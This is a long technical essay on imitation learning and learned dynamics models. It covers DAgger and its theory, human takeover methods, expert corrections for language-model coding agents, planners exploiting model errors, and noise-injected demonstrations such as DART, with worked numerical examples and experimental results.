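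1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action the expert would take there.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the policy that performs best in a final test.

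The learner's actions determine which states enter the data, but they never become training targets. All the labels come from the expert.

The learner that never returns to the two-state road leaves it in about 9.5% of its 100-step episodes, so the expert first gets an off-road state to label after about ten episodes on average. A round of 50 episodes has a more than 99% chance of including at least one such state. If the retrained policy then always turns back immediately, its expected loss falls from 4.9 steps per episode to 0.1.

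DAgger also bounds the ratio d^π/μ from concentrability theory, which can be infinite when the training set contains only expert recordings. After N rounds of equal size, each policy that collected data contributes 1/N of the states in the training set, so the ratio for that policy is at most N.

The first few policies may spend most of their time in states that a better policy would never visit. DAgger can therefore let the expert act at each step with probability β, which shrinks from round to round. The chance that the expert acts at all during an episode of T steps is at most Tβ. If β starts at 1 and halves every round, this chance is below 1% by round 15 for T = 100. New data then comes almost entirely from the learner's own driving.

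### Why one of the policies must do well

The guarantee for DAgger comes from online learning, the study of decisions made in rounds where the loss becomes known only after each decision. In round n, the learner picks a policy π_n and then observes the loss ℓ_n(π) of every policy π it could have picked. For DAgger, ℓ_n(π) measures how much π disagrees with the expert on the states that π_n visits, so the loss changes as those states change from round to round.

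The average regret after N rounds is the learner's average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight:

(1/N) · Σ ℓ_n(π_n) − min over π of (1/N) · Σ ℓ_n(π).

A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret goes to zero as N grows. One candidate is follow-the-leader, which always picks the policy with the lowest total loss so far. Step 4 of DAgger does this by fitting a policy to the data from all rounds. Follow-the-leader is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex in the policy's parameters, or roughly, bowl-shaped and never too flat. A count of wrong actions does not have this shape, so the theory uses a strongly convex loss that is never smaller than the error rate.

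The loss ℓ_n(π_n) measures the errors of π_n on the states that π_n visits, which behaviour cloning never measures. Let ε_N be the loss of the best single policy on the combined data. Because the regret is small, the average of ℓ_n(π_n) over the rounds is at most ε_N plus a small term. At least one policy in the sequence does no worse than this average, so its loss on the states it visits is about ε_N or less.

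To turn this into a statement about cost, Ross and colleagues use the recoverability constant u. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. Start with an episode in which the expert takes every step, and hand over the steps to the learner one at a time, beginning with the first. Each handover adds at most u times the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at that step. Over T steps this gives

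J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + u · T · ε,

where ε is the learner's error rate on its own states. For the best policy in DAgger's sequence, ε is about ε_N. With unlimited data in each round, the number of rounds needed is proportional to uT, apart from logarithmic factors.

On the two-state road, u is 1 because the expert can undo any wrong action at the next step. With T = 100 and error rates measured on the learner's own states, the bound is 4.9 lost steps for the learner that never returns and 0.1 for the learner that turns back at once. These bounds equal the learners' actual losses.

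If even the expert cannot get out of a ditch beside the road, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T². A tighter proof would not remove this growth, because Rajaraman and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, asking the expert for labels has no advantage over behaviour cloning.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point, and the game then puts it back in the centre. A human supplied the correct joystick position for each image, and the learner was a linear function of the image's pixels after it was shrunk to 25 by 19. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images.

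Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps from the expert, because most of those laps were very similar and contained no recoveries. DAgger almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. SMILe, one of the two algorithms that Ross and Bagnell had proposed in 2010, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. It produces a random mixture of all the policies trained so far, including bad ones.

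In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The learner saw only features of the image and had to decide five times a second which of four buttons to press. After behaviour cloning, Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings contained no examples of jumping from right beside an obstacle. DAgger's policies also got stuck there in the early rounds, but the planner then labelled those states, and later policies learned to get free.

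Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. After 20 rounds of 5,000 examples each, Mario travelled 2,980 units on average with plain DAgger, and 3,030 when the planner also took some of the steps in early rounds, with a probability that halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest this helped because a stuck Mario otherwise fills the data with nearly identical images.

The third test was handwriting recognition on about 6,600 words. The classifier predicted the letters of each word from left to right, using its prediction for the previous letter as an input for the next one.

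| Training | Letters correct |
|---|---|
| each letter separately | 82.0% |
| with the correct previous letter as input | 83.6% |
| DAgger, with the predicted previous letter as input | 85.5% |

The gain is smaller than in the games, where a mistake affects every later input. In this task, a mistake changes only one part of the next input, and the image of the next letter stays the same.

All three tests had an unusually convenient expert or environment. The planner could calculate a good action in any state, however odd, and the letter labels were already in the data set. A kart that falls off its track costs nothing, which is not true of a car. (A 2026 method called WM-DAgger avoids real failures by generating recovery data with a video world model.)

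### When more rounds make the policy worse

The guarantee applies to one policy in the sequence, and finding that policy requires testing all of them. Practitioners often keep the last one because it has trained on the most data. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) showed that the last policy can be the worst.

The example uses AggreVaTe, a generalization of DAgger that weights each wrong action by its cost if the expert took over afterwards. An episode has two steps. The first state is 0, and the second is 10 times the first action. The only cost is the squared difference between the second action and the second state. The expert copies the state, so its cost is always zero. The learner has to use the same number x for both actions, but it can still do as well as the expert by choosing x = 0.

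If the learner starts with x = 1, the second state is 10, so the expert labels it 10. The learner changes x to 10, which makes the second state 100, so the expert labels it 100. The learner then sets x to 55, the average of the two labels.

| Round | x | Second state | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 81 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 8,100 |
| 3 | 55 | 550 | 245,025 |
| 4 | 220 | 2,200 | 3,920,400 |

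The expert's labels are correct in every round, but no single number fits them all, and each attempt to fit them changes which states the policy visits. In the earlier bound, ε_N is large even though the policy class contains a perfect policy, because the class has to fit the expert on the combined data, including states that only bad policies reach.

Cheng and Boots describe this with a stability constant θ, which is 10 in the example. It is the ratio of how strongly the training problem changes with the policy to how sharply the loss curves. If θ is below 1, the policies converge and the guarantee extends to the last one. If θ is above 1, the policies diverge on some problems.

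One remedy is to let the expert take a fixed share of the steps, but this share must be very large for long episodes. By the paper's formula, the expert must take about 99% of the steps if θ is 1.5 and T is 100. A more practical remedy is to keep a fixed weight on demonstrations from the expert's own states, which prevents the learner from drifting too far from those states.

A bad policy can also have a low average loss. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, give the example of a car that follows its lane well but is bad at avoiding collisions. Its average loss is low if most of the combined data is lane-following. They propose comparing each policy with the best possible policy for the states it currently visits, a measure they call dynamic regret. Their algorithm adjusts the strength of regularization during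 training. In simulated balancing and walking tasks, it reduced both dynamic regret and how much the policy jumped back and forth between rounds.

These analyses assume a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger and similar algorithms have often worked well with networks anyway. The divergence results are therefore a reason to test every policy in the sequence, but they do not show that DAgger usually fails.

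### Letting a human take over

DAgger is awkward for human experts because they have to label actions while the learner is in control. A person turning a steering wheel that isn't connected to the car can't feel whether the correction is too strong. Liu, Xu and colleagues point out in *How to Guide Your Learner* (2023) that this lack of feedback makes the labels worse, and that leaving a partly trained policy in control can be dangerous.

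Alternatively, the learner controls the system until the human takes over, and the training data then includes the human's recovery. Some versions leave the timing to the human, which Liu and colleagues consider unreliable because people are inconsistent about when they intervene. In other versions, the learner requests help when a state seems unfamiliar or risky.

Their own method, AdapMen, hands control to the expert when the learner's next action would lose more than a threshold p compared with the expert's. They prove that the learner's total shortfall is at most

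p · T + δ · ε · T²,

where δ is the share of steps on which the expert intervenes and ε is the learner's remaining error rate on those steps. If p is 0, the expert takes every step, δ is 1, and the method is behaviour cloning. Now suppose that T = 100, ε = 0.001, p = 0.01 and the expert intervenes on 5% of steps. The bound is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, compared with 10 for behaviour cloning. It doesn't contain the recoverability constant u, because the expert takes over before the learner can execute a very costly action. In practice the expert has to judge how costly an action would be, which is difficult without a good estimate of the future. In a driving simulator and in Atari games, AdapMen came close to the expert's performance with much less expert involvement than earlier methods.

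Robot developers now combine takeovers with reinforcement learning. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, published a method called Recap in November 2025. A robot first learns from demonstrations, then attempts tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso, and a remote operator takes over to correct its mistakes. The robot also learns from its own successful and failed attempts, using a value function to tell better actions from worse ones. The company reported that Recap more than doubled the rate of completed work on some of the hardest tasks, but this gain comes from the whole method, not just the corrections.

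### Models that continue their own text

Language models have the same mismatch between training and use. In standard training, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, but when it generates text, it continues from its own tokens, including the wrong ones. Researchers call this exposure bias.

The handwriting test was an early example. Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 formula by Matti Kääriäinen for how bad the effect can be. Suppose the correct sequence alternates between 0 and 1, and the model has learned to write the opposite of the previous symbol with probability 0.99. When the previous symbol is always correct, the model makes an average of one mistake per 100 symbols. When it continues its own output, one slip makes every following symbol wrong until a second slip cancels the first, and the expected number of mistakes in 100 symbols rises to about 29.

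Scheduled sampling, a training method from 2015, replaces some of the correct earlier tokens with the model's own predictions, more often as training goes on. It resembles DAgger, except that no expert labels the new states, so the target remains the next token of the recorded text. If the recorded text is "she drank a cup of tea" and the model predicts "tea" in place of "a", the target after "she drank tea" is still "cup", although no competent writer would continue that way. This problem does not arise in handwriting recognition, because the correct letter at each position stays the same whatever the model predicted before.

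A stronger language model can act as the expert and judge the new states properly. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and a teacher model evaluates each token. The penalty for a token is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's. If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the penalty is ln 10, or about 2.3. As in DAgger, the states come from the student, but the teacher scores the student's tokens instead of choosing tokens for it to imitate.

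This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) also describes a cold-start problem. In a long task, a weak student often fails early, and the teacher's feedback is then wasted on text from an attempt that has already failed.

### Agents that fix software

Language-model agents often do long tasks, running commands and reading the results over many turns. Several recent experiments use software repair, where an agent gets a description of a bug, searches the code, edits it and submits a patch, which unit tests then check. The agent's state is the whole history of the session, so an early mistake stays in its input even after the agent has undone it.

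*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far students drift from their expert. Two students and the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted ten problems 50 times each. Both students had already trained on Claude's sessions by behaviour cloning. A separate model converted the histories at each turn into vectors, and the paper measured covariate shift as the distance between the students' vectors and the expert's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. Different batches of the expert's own sessions stayed close to each other, so the growth was not just the normal spread of long sessions. But the measure also counts harmless differences in approach, so a large distance does not by itself mean worse work.

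In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, a summary written for Scale AI of his research there, Lauffer gives two reasons against using DAgger unchanged. Asking the expert for a separate action at every turn takes a lot of computation, because the expert has to process the history again each time. Also, unit tests can check a finished patch but not an individual suggested action.

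The researchers therefore let the student begin each session and switched to the expert at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert finished the session without being told that another model had started it. They kept only sessions whose patch passed the tests, removed very repetitive ones, and trained the student only on the expert's turns. The results below are for a student with 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

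| Additional training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| none | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert sessions | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected and 961 expert sessions | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected and 2,000 expert sessions | 40.0% |
| best mix, also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| best mix, without removing repetitive sessions | 36.4% |

Training on fewer than 2,000 sessions, half of which included corrections, worked better than training on 3,000 sessions without corrections. Training on the student's turns as well removed almost all of the gain, even though every session ended in a working patch. The student's states are useful only when labelled with the expert's actions. Combining corrections with ordinary demonstrations worked better than using either alone, which is consistent with the remedy Cheng and Boots suggested, although this experiment did not test their theory. The algorithm lacks a no-regret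 guarantee because the expert's actions produce the states after the switch.

Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original DAgger. They chose at random whether the student or the teacher acted at each turn, and reduced the teacher's share of turns as training went on. The teacher supplied a label at every turn, even when the student acted. They also tried a version where the student starts and the teacher finishes, much like the method above. The students were two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. The scores cover the 466 issues in SWE-bench Verified that ran on their system.

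| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| teacher demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| on-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, random turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The reinforcement learning runs used a smaller set of 293 training tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable with the rest. With 466 issues, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so some of the smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance. But the methods rank in the same order for both students, so chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

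Other measurements by Li and colleagues are consistent with both problems they wanted to solve. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4B student resolved 20 of 100 test issues with DAgger and 13 with on-policy distillation, as one would expect if early sessions without a teacher mostly fail. They also measured how much the student's token probabilities differed from the teacher's in sessions run by the student. With demonstrations alone, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

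A session history almost never occurs twice, so even DAgger cannot make the ratio d^π/μ finite on new tasks. The expert's corrections help with new bugs only because the network gives similar outputs for similar histories.

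## Coverage and the accuracy of learned dynamics models, from 2012

DAgger needs an expert to say what to do in the states the learner reaches. A learner with a dynamics model can plan its own actions there, provided the model predicts those states correctly. Control engineers call building such models from measurements "system identification".

Researchers in system identification have long known that the inputs must vary in the data used to fit a model. Suppose a car's speed at the next step is 0.9v + 0.5u, where v is its current speed and u is the throttle setting, and the driver always sets u to 0.2v. The speed then never changes, and the formulas v + 0u and 0.8v + 1.0u fit the recordings as well as the true one does. The three formulas give different predictions for any other throttle setting a planner tries. The usual remedy is persistent excitation, which means varying the inputs enough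 to reveal every independent way the system can respond. For this car, a few throttle changes unrelated to the speed would determine both coefficients.

Persistent excitation leads to the right model only under realizability, the assumption that the fitted class contains the true system. Otherwise, the best model in the class depends on where the data come from. Suppose air drag at speed v is 0.01v² and the class contains only straight lines. The best line for data near 10 metres per second predicts a drag of 5 at 30 metres per second, where the true value is 9. Data from all speeds would give a different line, still wrong at most speeds.

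### The price of planning in a wrong model

In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) asked what a learner can expect without realizability. They first analysed the simplest procedure, in which the learner draws state-action pairs from a data distribution μ, observes the next state for each, fits a model once and plans in it. They assumed the planner knows the cost of every state and action.

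The model error ε is the L1 distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state, averaged over μ. The L1 distance is twice the total variation distance, so it lies between 0 and 2. Let C(π) be the largest ratio d^π/μ for a single policy π, where d^π now gives less weight to later steps because of the discount factor γ. If the cost of a step varies by at most R, the planned policy π̂ satisfies, for any comparison policy π′,

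J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + ½ · [C(π̂) + C(π′)] · γR/(1−γ)² · ε.

This is their Theorem 3.1. The term ε_plan is how much π′ outperforms π̂ in the model, and it is zero if the planner finds the best policy there.

The proof compares each policy's true cost with its cost in the model. A wrong prediction at one step can change the cost of every later step, so the two costs differ by at most γR/(2(1−γ)²) times the model error in the states the policy visits under the true dynamics. That error is at most C(π) · ε. The planner may choose π̂ over a better policy π′ because the model overestimates the cost of π′, underestimates the cost of π̂, or both. Adding the bounds on these two errors gives the last term of the theorem.

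With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1, the factor γR/(1−γ)² is 90, and a policy's total cost is at most 10. If ε is 0.001 and both ratios are 1, the model-error term is 0.09. If the planned policy's ratio is 100 and the other ratio is still 1, the term is about 4.5, nearly half of the largest possible total cost.

An ε of 0.001 is already a demanding standard. A model that names a single next state in a deterministic system can get only one prediction in 2,000 wrong. A learner that fits probabilities cannot measure the L1 distance from samples, so it minimizes log loss. Ross and Bagnell's conversion guarantees an L1 error of 0.001 only when the model's average log loss is within 0.0000005 of the true system's.

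### Why the planner finds the errors

A driver's choice between two routes shows how a planned policy can get a ratio of 100. The main road costs 0.51 per step because of traffic. A turn-off leads to a bridge, where the car always joins a queue that never moves and costs 1 per step. Of 1,000 recorded steps, one takes the turn-off, ten are in the queue, and 989 are on the main road. The model is exact everywhere except at the turn-off, where it assigns equal probability to the queue and to a clear bridge that costs nothing. Its L1 error there is 1, and since the turn-off makes up a thousandth of the data, ε is 0.001.

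| Route | Total cost in the model | True total cost |
|---|---|---|
| main road | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| bridge | 5.01 | 9.51 |

The planner chooses the bridge and loses 4.41. The first step has a tenth of the total weight when γ is 0.9, so the ratio at the turn-off is 0.1/0.001 = 100. The ratio is 90 in the queue and about 1 for the main road. The bound is 4.55, only slightly above the actual loss, and Ross and Bagnell state that it holds with equality in some examples.

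If the model had overestimated the cost of crossing the bridge, the planner would have stayed on the main road and lost nothing. The planner tends to avoid routes whose cost the model overestimates and choose those whose cost it underestimates. Suppose ten little-used routes each truly cost 5, and the model's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6. The estimates are right on average, but with probability 99.9% at least one of them is 4, and the planner picks a route with that estimate. A larger search makes this worse because it gives the planner more errors to choose from.

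The two ratios play the same role in the theorem, but C(π′) only restricts which policies the learner can be expected to match, since it is large for a policy that spends its time where there are almost no data. C(π̂) is harder to control because nobody knows π̂ before fitting the model. To be safe, the data must cover every policy the planner might choose, and Ross and Bagnell note that the best μ is then often uniform. Uniform data on a million state-action pairs still allow a ratio of up to a million, and on many physical systems nobody can collect such data. If the data come from one existing controller, C(π̂) can be infinite and the planned policy can be arbitrarily worse than that controller.

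More data from the same source removes the part of ε that comes from a small sample, but not the error of the best model in the class. The theorem multiplies that error by the same two ratios.

### Half the data from the current policy

Ross and Bagnell's remedy adapts DAgger to dynamics models. In each round, half of the new transitions come from a fixed exploration distribution and half from running the current policy in the real system. The learner fits a model to all the data so far, plans in it to get the next policy, and repeats. The best policy in the sequence then satisfies

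J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + C(π′) · γR/(1−γ)² · ε,

where C(π′) compares π′ with the exploration distribution, and ε is each model's error on the data from its own policy's round, averaged over the rounds.

The planned policy's ratio no longer appears because half of each round's data comes from the planned policy. In the earlier proof, the loss depended on half the sum of two errors, one in the states of π̂ and one in the states of π′. The learner now measures the first error directly, and the second is at most C(π′) times the error on the exploration data. Since C(π′) is at least 1, half the sum is at most C(π′) times ε, the average error on the two halves of the data. For C(π′) = 1 and ε = 0.001, the term falls from 4.5 back to 0.09.

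In the bridge example, the first planned policy goes straight into the queue. If the next round adds 1,000 transitions, about 50 of them show the turn-off leading to the queue, and the new model no longer predicts that the bridge will be clear half the time.

Over many rounds, ε approaches the error of the best single model on the combined data, by the no-regret argument for DAgger. This holds even though each policy comes from a model fitted before that policy's own data existed, which may fail in the new places the policy visits. The method can still fail if no model in the class fits the combined data well, but the engineer can see this from the high training error. With a model fitted only once, the training error can be low even when the resulting controller is bad.

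Ideally, the exploration data come from the states that a good policy visits, so expert demonstrations are a suitable source. If π′ is the expert, C(π′) is 1. The same recordings that give a cloned policy no guidance off the road are enough here, because the learner collects the missing data in its own trials. The expert does not have to label those trials, since the real system supplies the correct next state. But the method requires running half-trained controllers on the real system, which an offline learner cannot do.

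Engineers before Ross and Bagnell had also alternated between fitting a model and testing a controller. Abbeel and Ng published a version with guarantees in 2005 that added demonstrations only in the first round. After 100 rounds of equal size, the demonstrations make up 1% of the data. If the model class cannot fit all the data, the fitted model may be less accurate on the demonstrations so that it can fit the learner's own flights better. Ross and Bagnell therefore kept demonstrations at half of the data.

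### Hovering and flying a funnel

They tested the method on Abbeel and Ng's helicopter simulator, which has 21 state variables and 4 controls. The first task was to hover for 20 seconds, or 400 steps, in random gusts. The learner fitted a linear model and got 100 new transitions per round, for 50 rounds. A harder version ran for 100 rounds and delayed each control by one step. The state did not include the previous control, so no model in the class could be correct.

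Ross and Bagnell used three sources of exploration data: random disturbances around the desired flight path, an expert controller, and the expert with noise added to its controls. They repeated each experiment 20 times. The iterative method learned to hover well from all three sources, in both the version with the delay and the version without it. Fitting a single model to the same amount of exploration data worked with only one source in each version. Abbeel and Ng's method improved at first and then levelled off.

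The iterative method beat the expert in hovering. The expert planned with a linear approximation of the true dynamics around a perfect hover, but gusts and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from that point. The learner's linear model better fit the states the helicopter reached. A policy-gradient method, which uses no dynamics model, barely improved with 100 transitions per round. With 500 per round, its average total cost was still about 15,000 after 100 rounds.

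The second task was a nose-in funnel, four circles of radius 5 with the nose pointing at the centre. Each method got 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds, 50,000 in total. The iterative method again succeeded with every source of exploration data, and the single fitted model did not. All of these flights were simulated.

When new trials are impossible, the designer can instead keep the planner close to the existing data. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* does this with a second network, trained on the same trajectories as the dynamics model. A denoising autoencoder learns to restore corrupted examples, so it changes a familiar trajectory little and an unfamiliar one a lot. Penalizing large changes improved planning with both gradient-based and gradient-free search. Pessimistic methods for offline learning, which lower the value of actions with little support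 in the data, later gave this idea guarantees. Somalwar (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, still cites the exploitation of model errors as the motivation for numerous heuristics.

### Prediction over many steps

To evaluate a plan, a planner usually feeds each predicted state back into the model to get the next one. This is called a rollout. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, studied how the errors accumulate. Suppose the model's error is at most ε for every true state, and two inputs a distance x apart lead to predictions at most Lx apart. After k predictions, the error is at most

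ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

Each step multiplies the existing error by up to L and adds a new error of up to ε. The bound for ε = 0.01 is as follows.

| Predictions | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

The bound in Theorem 3.1 grows only with the square of the horizon because it counts how often the model is in the wrong state, which limits the error at each step. An error measured as a distance has no such limit. A smaller L is not always better, however. In his thesis, Venkatraman (2017) points out that the predictions of a model with L below 1 eventually stop changing. His one-step model of a fireplace video drifted to an average image of the fire.

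In *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues fitted a linear model to a toy slot car on a real track. The model was unstable because its largest eigenvalue, which plays the role of L over long rollouts, was 1.0122. An eigenvalue of that size multiplies an error by about 1.8 over 50 steps and 38 over 300. The prediction error was 0.0125 of a lap at 50 steps, so a test of short forecasts would have shown almost nothing wrong, but by 300 steps it was 0.54 of a lap and the prediction was useless.

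### Training a model on its own predictions

A learned dynamics model is trained on real observations, but during a rollout it takes its own predictions as input, so its errors can compound. *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (Talvitie, 2014) introduced a small game called Mini-Golf that illustrates the problem. The player has one shot and must time it so that a sliding cover is over a pit when the ball arrives. The model predicts each pixel from a small surrounding patch, which is slightly too narrow to show whether the ball is about to hit a wall. As a result, a rollout sometimes contains a stray black pixel. Real images never have stray pixels, so the model wasn't trained on any images like this one. Its next predictions are unreliable, and within a few steps the picture is noise.

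Talvitie's remedy, hallucinated replay, replaces some training inputs with the model's own predictions but keeps the real next image as the target. The model still produces stray pixels, but it learns that they disappear. The planner was nearly perfect with hallucinated replay but no better than random choice with ordinary training, even though hallucinated replay did not improve the model's one-step accuracy and in one variant made it much lower. Comparing one-step error on the data therefore would not have identified the model that was useful for planning.

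Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell turned the same idea into an algorithm, Data as Demonstrator.

1. Fit a model to the recorded transitions.
2. Start at the first state of each recording and roll the model out.
3. Pair the predicted state at each time t with the recorded state at time t + 1.
4. Add these pairs to the data, refit the model and repeat, then keep the version with the lowest error on separate recordings.

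This method is DAgger with the recording as the expert. It needs no new measurements, which matters because the predicted states may be physically impossible. If a model predicts that a pendulum on a 1-metre string is 1.1 metres from its pivot, no experiment can start from that state. For linear and kernel regression with a regularized squared loss, the DAgger analysis bounds the total error over T steps by a multiple of T times the loss of the best single model on the combined data. The error bound then grows linearly with T instead of exponentially, provided one model can fit both the real transitions and the artificial corrections.

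Venkatraman's thesis gives the average error over whole rollouts, relative to the size of the signal.

| System | One-step training | Data as Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| pendulum | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| pole balanced on a cart | 19.7 | 8.5 |
| simulated helicopter | 44.2 | 25.3 |

With random forests instead of kernel regression, the method's gain on the helicopter was only 0.3%. On the slot car, the method lowered the largest eigenvalue to 0.9986 and reduced the error at 300 steps from 0.54 to 0.029 of a lap. *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* (Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to systems with control inputs, including physical robots.

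The correction can be wrong if the world is random. Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a coin that someone tosses once and then leaves on the table. A perfect model will sometimes predict tails when the recording has heads. From that training pair, the model learns that tails turns into heads, which never happens. Talvitie proved that, for deterministic systems and rollouts whose actions do not depend on the state, a model's error on its own predictions gives a tighter bound on planning mistakes than its one-step error does.

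Training can become unstable even when the model class contains a perfect model. In Talvitie's experiments with a shooting game, performance collapsed as training rollouts grew longer. Long rollouts produced nonsensical images, and learning to "correct" them taught the model that targets can appear from nowhere, which made the next rollouts worse. Using a separate model for each step of the rollout prevented this, and in practice, keeping training rollouts short did too. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) addressed a related problem, which is that a planner also needs a reward for each impossible state the model predicts, but recorded data contain no such rewards.

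*Long-Term Prediction of Natural Video Sequences with Robust Video Predictors* (2023) still uses the basic method. It feeds predicted frames back as training inputs, over more steps as training goes on, and reports much better long-term predictions. One can also train a separate predictor for each number of steps ahead, which Somalwar describes as a partial workaround for compounding error.

None of this shows the effect of an action that nobody recorded. The rollouts in Data as Demonstrator follow the recorded actions. On the two-state road the expert always went straight, so the extra training pairs never contain a turn.

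## Adding noise to demonstrations, from 2017

Noise injection pushes an expert off course so that it demonstrates how to recover. A computer adds random disturbances to the expert's actions during the demonstration, and the expert has to correct their effects. The recordings then contain recoveries even though the learner has never acted.

The computer pairs each state with the action the expert intended, without the added noise. This avoids one of Pomerleau's objections to having the driver swerve on purpose, which was that the network would also learn to swerve.

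On the two-state road, suppose the computer turns the car off the road with probability 0.05 at each on-road step, and the expert turns back at the next step. In the long run, the share p of off-road states satisfies p = 0.05 · (1 − p), so p is about 4.8%. Fifty recordings of 100 steps contain roughly 240 off-road states, all labeled "turn". If the labels were the executed actions instead, 5% of the on-road states would also be labeled "turn", and a cloned policy would drive off the road at that rate.

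No policy can now visit the off-road state more than about 21 times as often as that state appears in the data. For state-action pairs, the ratio d^π/μ is still infinite for any policy that turns off the road, because the expert never intends that action. Behaviour cloning does not need such pairs, since it only has to learn the right action in each state.

### Fitting the noise to the learner's errors

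Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) proposed DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), which chooses the noise so that the disturbed expert makes the mistakes the trained policy is likely to make.

1. Record some demonstrations and train a policy on them.
2. In demonstrations held out from training, compare the policy's action with the expert's intended action in every state.
3. Fit Gaussian noise to these differences, and scale it to the error expected from the final policy.
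4. Record new demonstrations with this noise, add them to the data, retrain and repeat.

Let e_t be the vector of differences between the learner's and the expert's controls at step t. The fitted covariance matrix Σ̂ is the average of e_t e_tᵀ, and the scaled one is

Σ = α / (T · tr Σ̂) · Σ̂,

where tr Σ̂ is the sum of the diagonal entries and α is the designer's guess at the final policy's total squared error per episode. Suppose a learner's typical error is 0.2 in steering and 0.1 in throttle. Then tr Σ̂ = 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, which makes a total of 5 over 100 steps. If the designer expects 15, the variances triple, and the noise has standard deviations of about 0.35 and 0.17. If the learner tends to accelerate when it steers too far left, the off-diagonal entries of Σ̂ reproduce that combination too.

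The road example shows why the scaling is needed. With discrete actions, the fitted noise picks a wrong action as often as the learner disagrees with the expert. For the learner that never returns to the road, that is 0.1% of the time. Without scaling, only about five states in 50 recordings would be off the road, because the expert turns back at once, whereas the learner spends 4.9% of its steps there.

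The theory behind DART bounds the gap between the learner's loss on the disturbed expert's states and its loss on its own states. If the loss per step is at most 1, the gap is at most T · √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of an episode's probability under the learner to its probability under the disturbed expert. Without noise, D is infinite if the learner ever takes an action that a deterministic expert never takes. Gaussian noise makes D finite, and Laskey and colleagues' proof that DART improves on behaviour cloning relies only on this change from infinite to finite. But the gap can never exceed T, so the bound is informative only if D is below 2.

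#### Size matters more than shape

Noise that is too weak yields demonstrations almost identical to undisturbed ones, while noise that is too strong, or that disturbs controls the learner already gets right, wastes demonstrations on states the learner will rarely reach. To test this, Laskey and colleagues drew noise covariances of random shape and scaled them to several sizes. With a total variance of 0.5, the random shapes did as well as DART, but much smaller or larger noise could lead to drastically higher losses.

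They also reported that isotropic noise, which has the same variance in every direction, did badly. But they set its variance to 1 for each control, or 17 in total for a simulated humanoid with 17 controls. The noise may have failed because it was too large, so this result is only weak evidence that the noise needs a carefully fitted shape.

#### Walking and grasping

The main experiments used four walking tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with a trained neural network as the expert. DART performed as well as DAgger on all four, while behaviour cloning did worse on two. On the humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time, because DAgger retrained after every demonstration. Adding noise to the expert's actions also reduced its reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas the partly trained policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert.

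In a physical test, a Toyota robot had to push household objects aside to clear a path to a mustard bottle. Four people each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more under each method.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| behaviour cloning | 49% |
| DART, expected error 3 times the measured one | 79% |
| DART, expected error 6 times the measured one | 72% |

Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too difficult for the human demonstrators to handle. With 20 trials per policy, though, the gap between 79% and 72% could easily be due to chance. The gain over behaviour cloning is much larger. The physical test did not include DAgger, so the claim that noise can replace interactive correction is supported only by the simulations.

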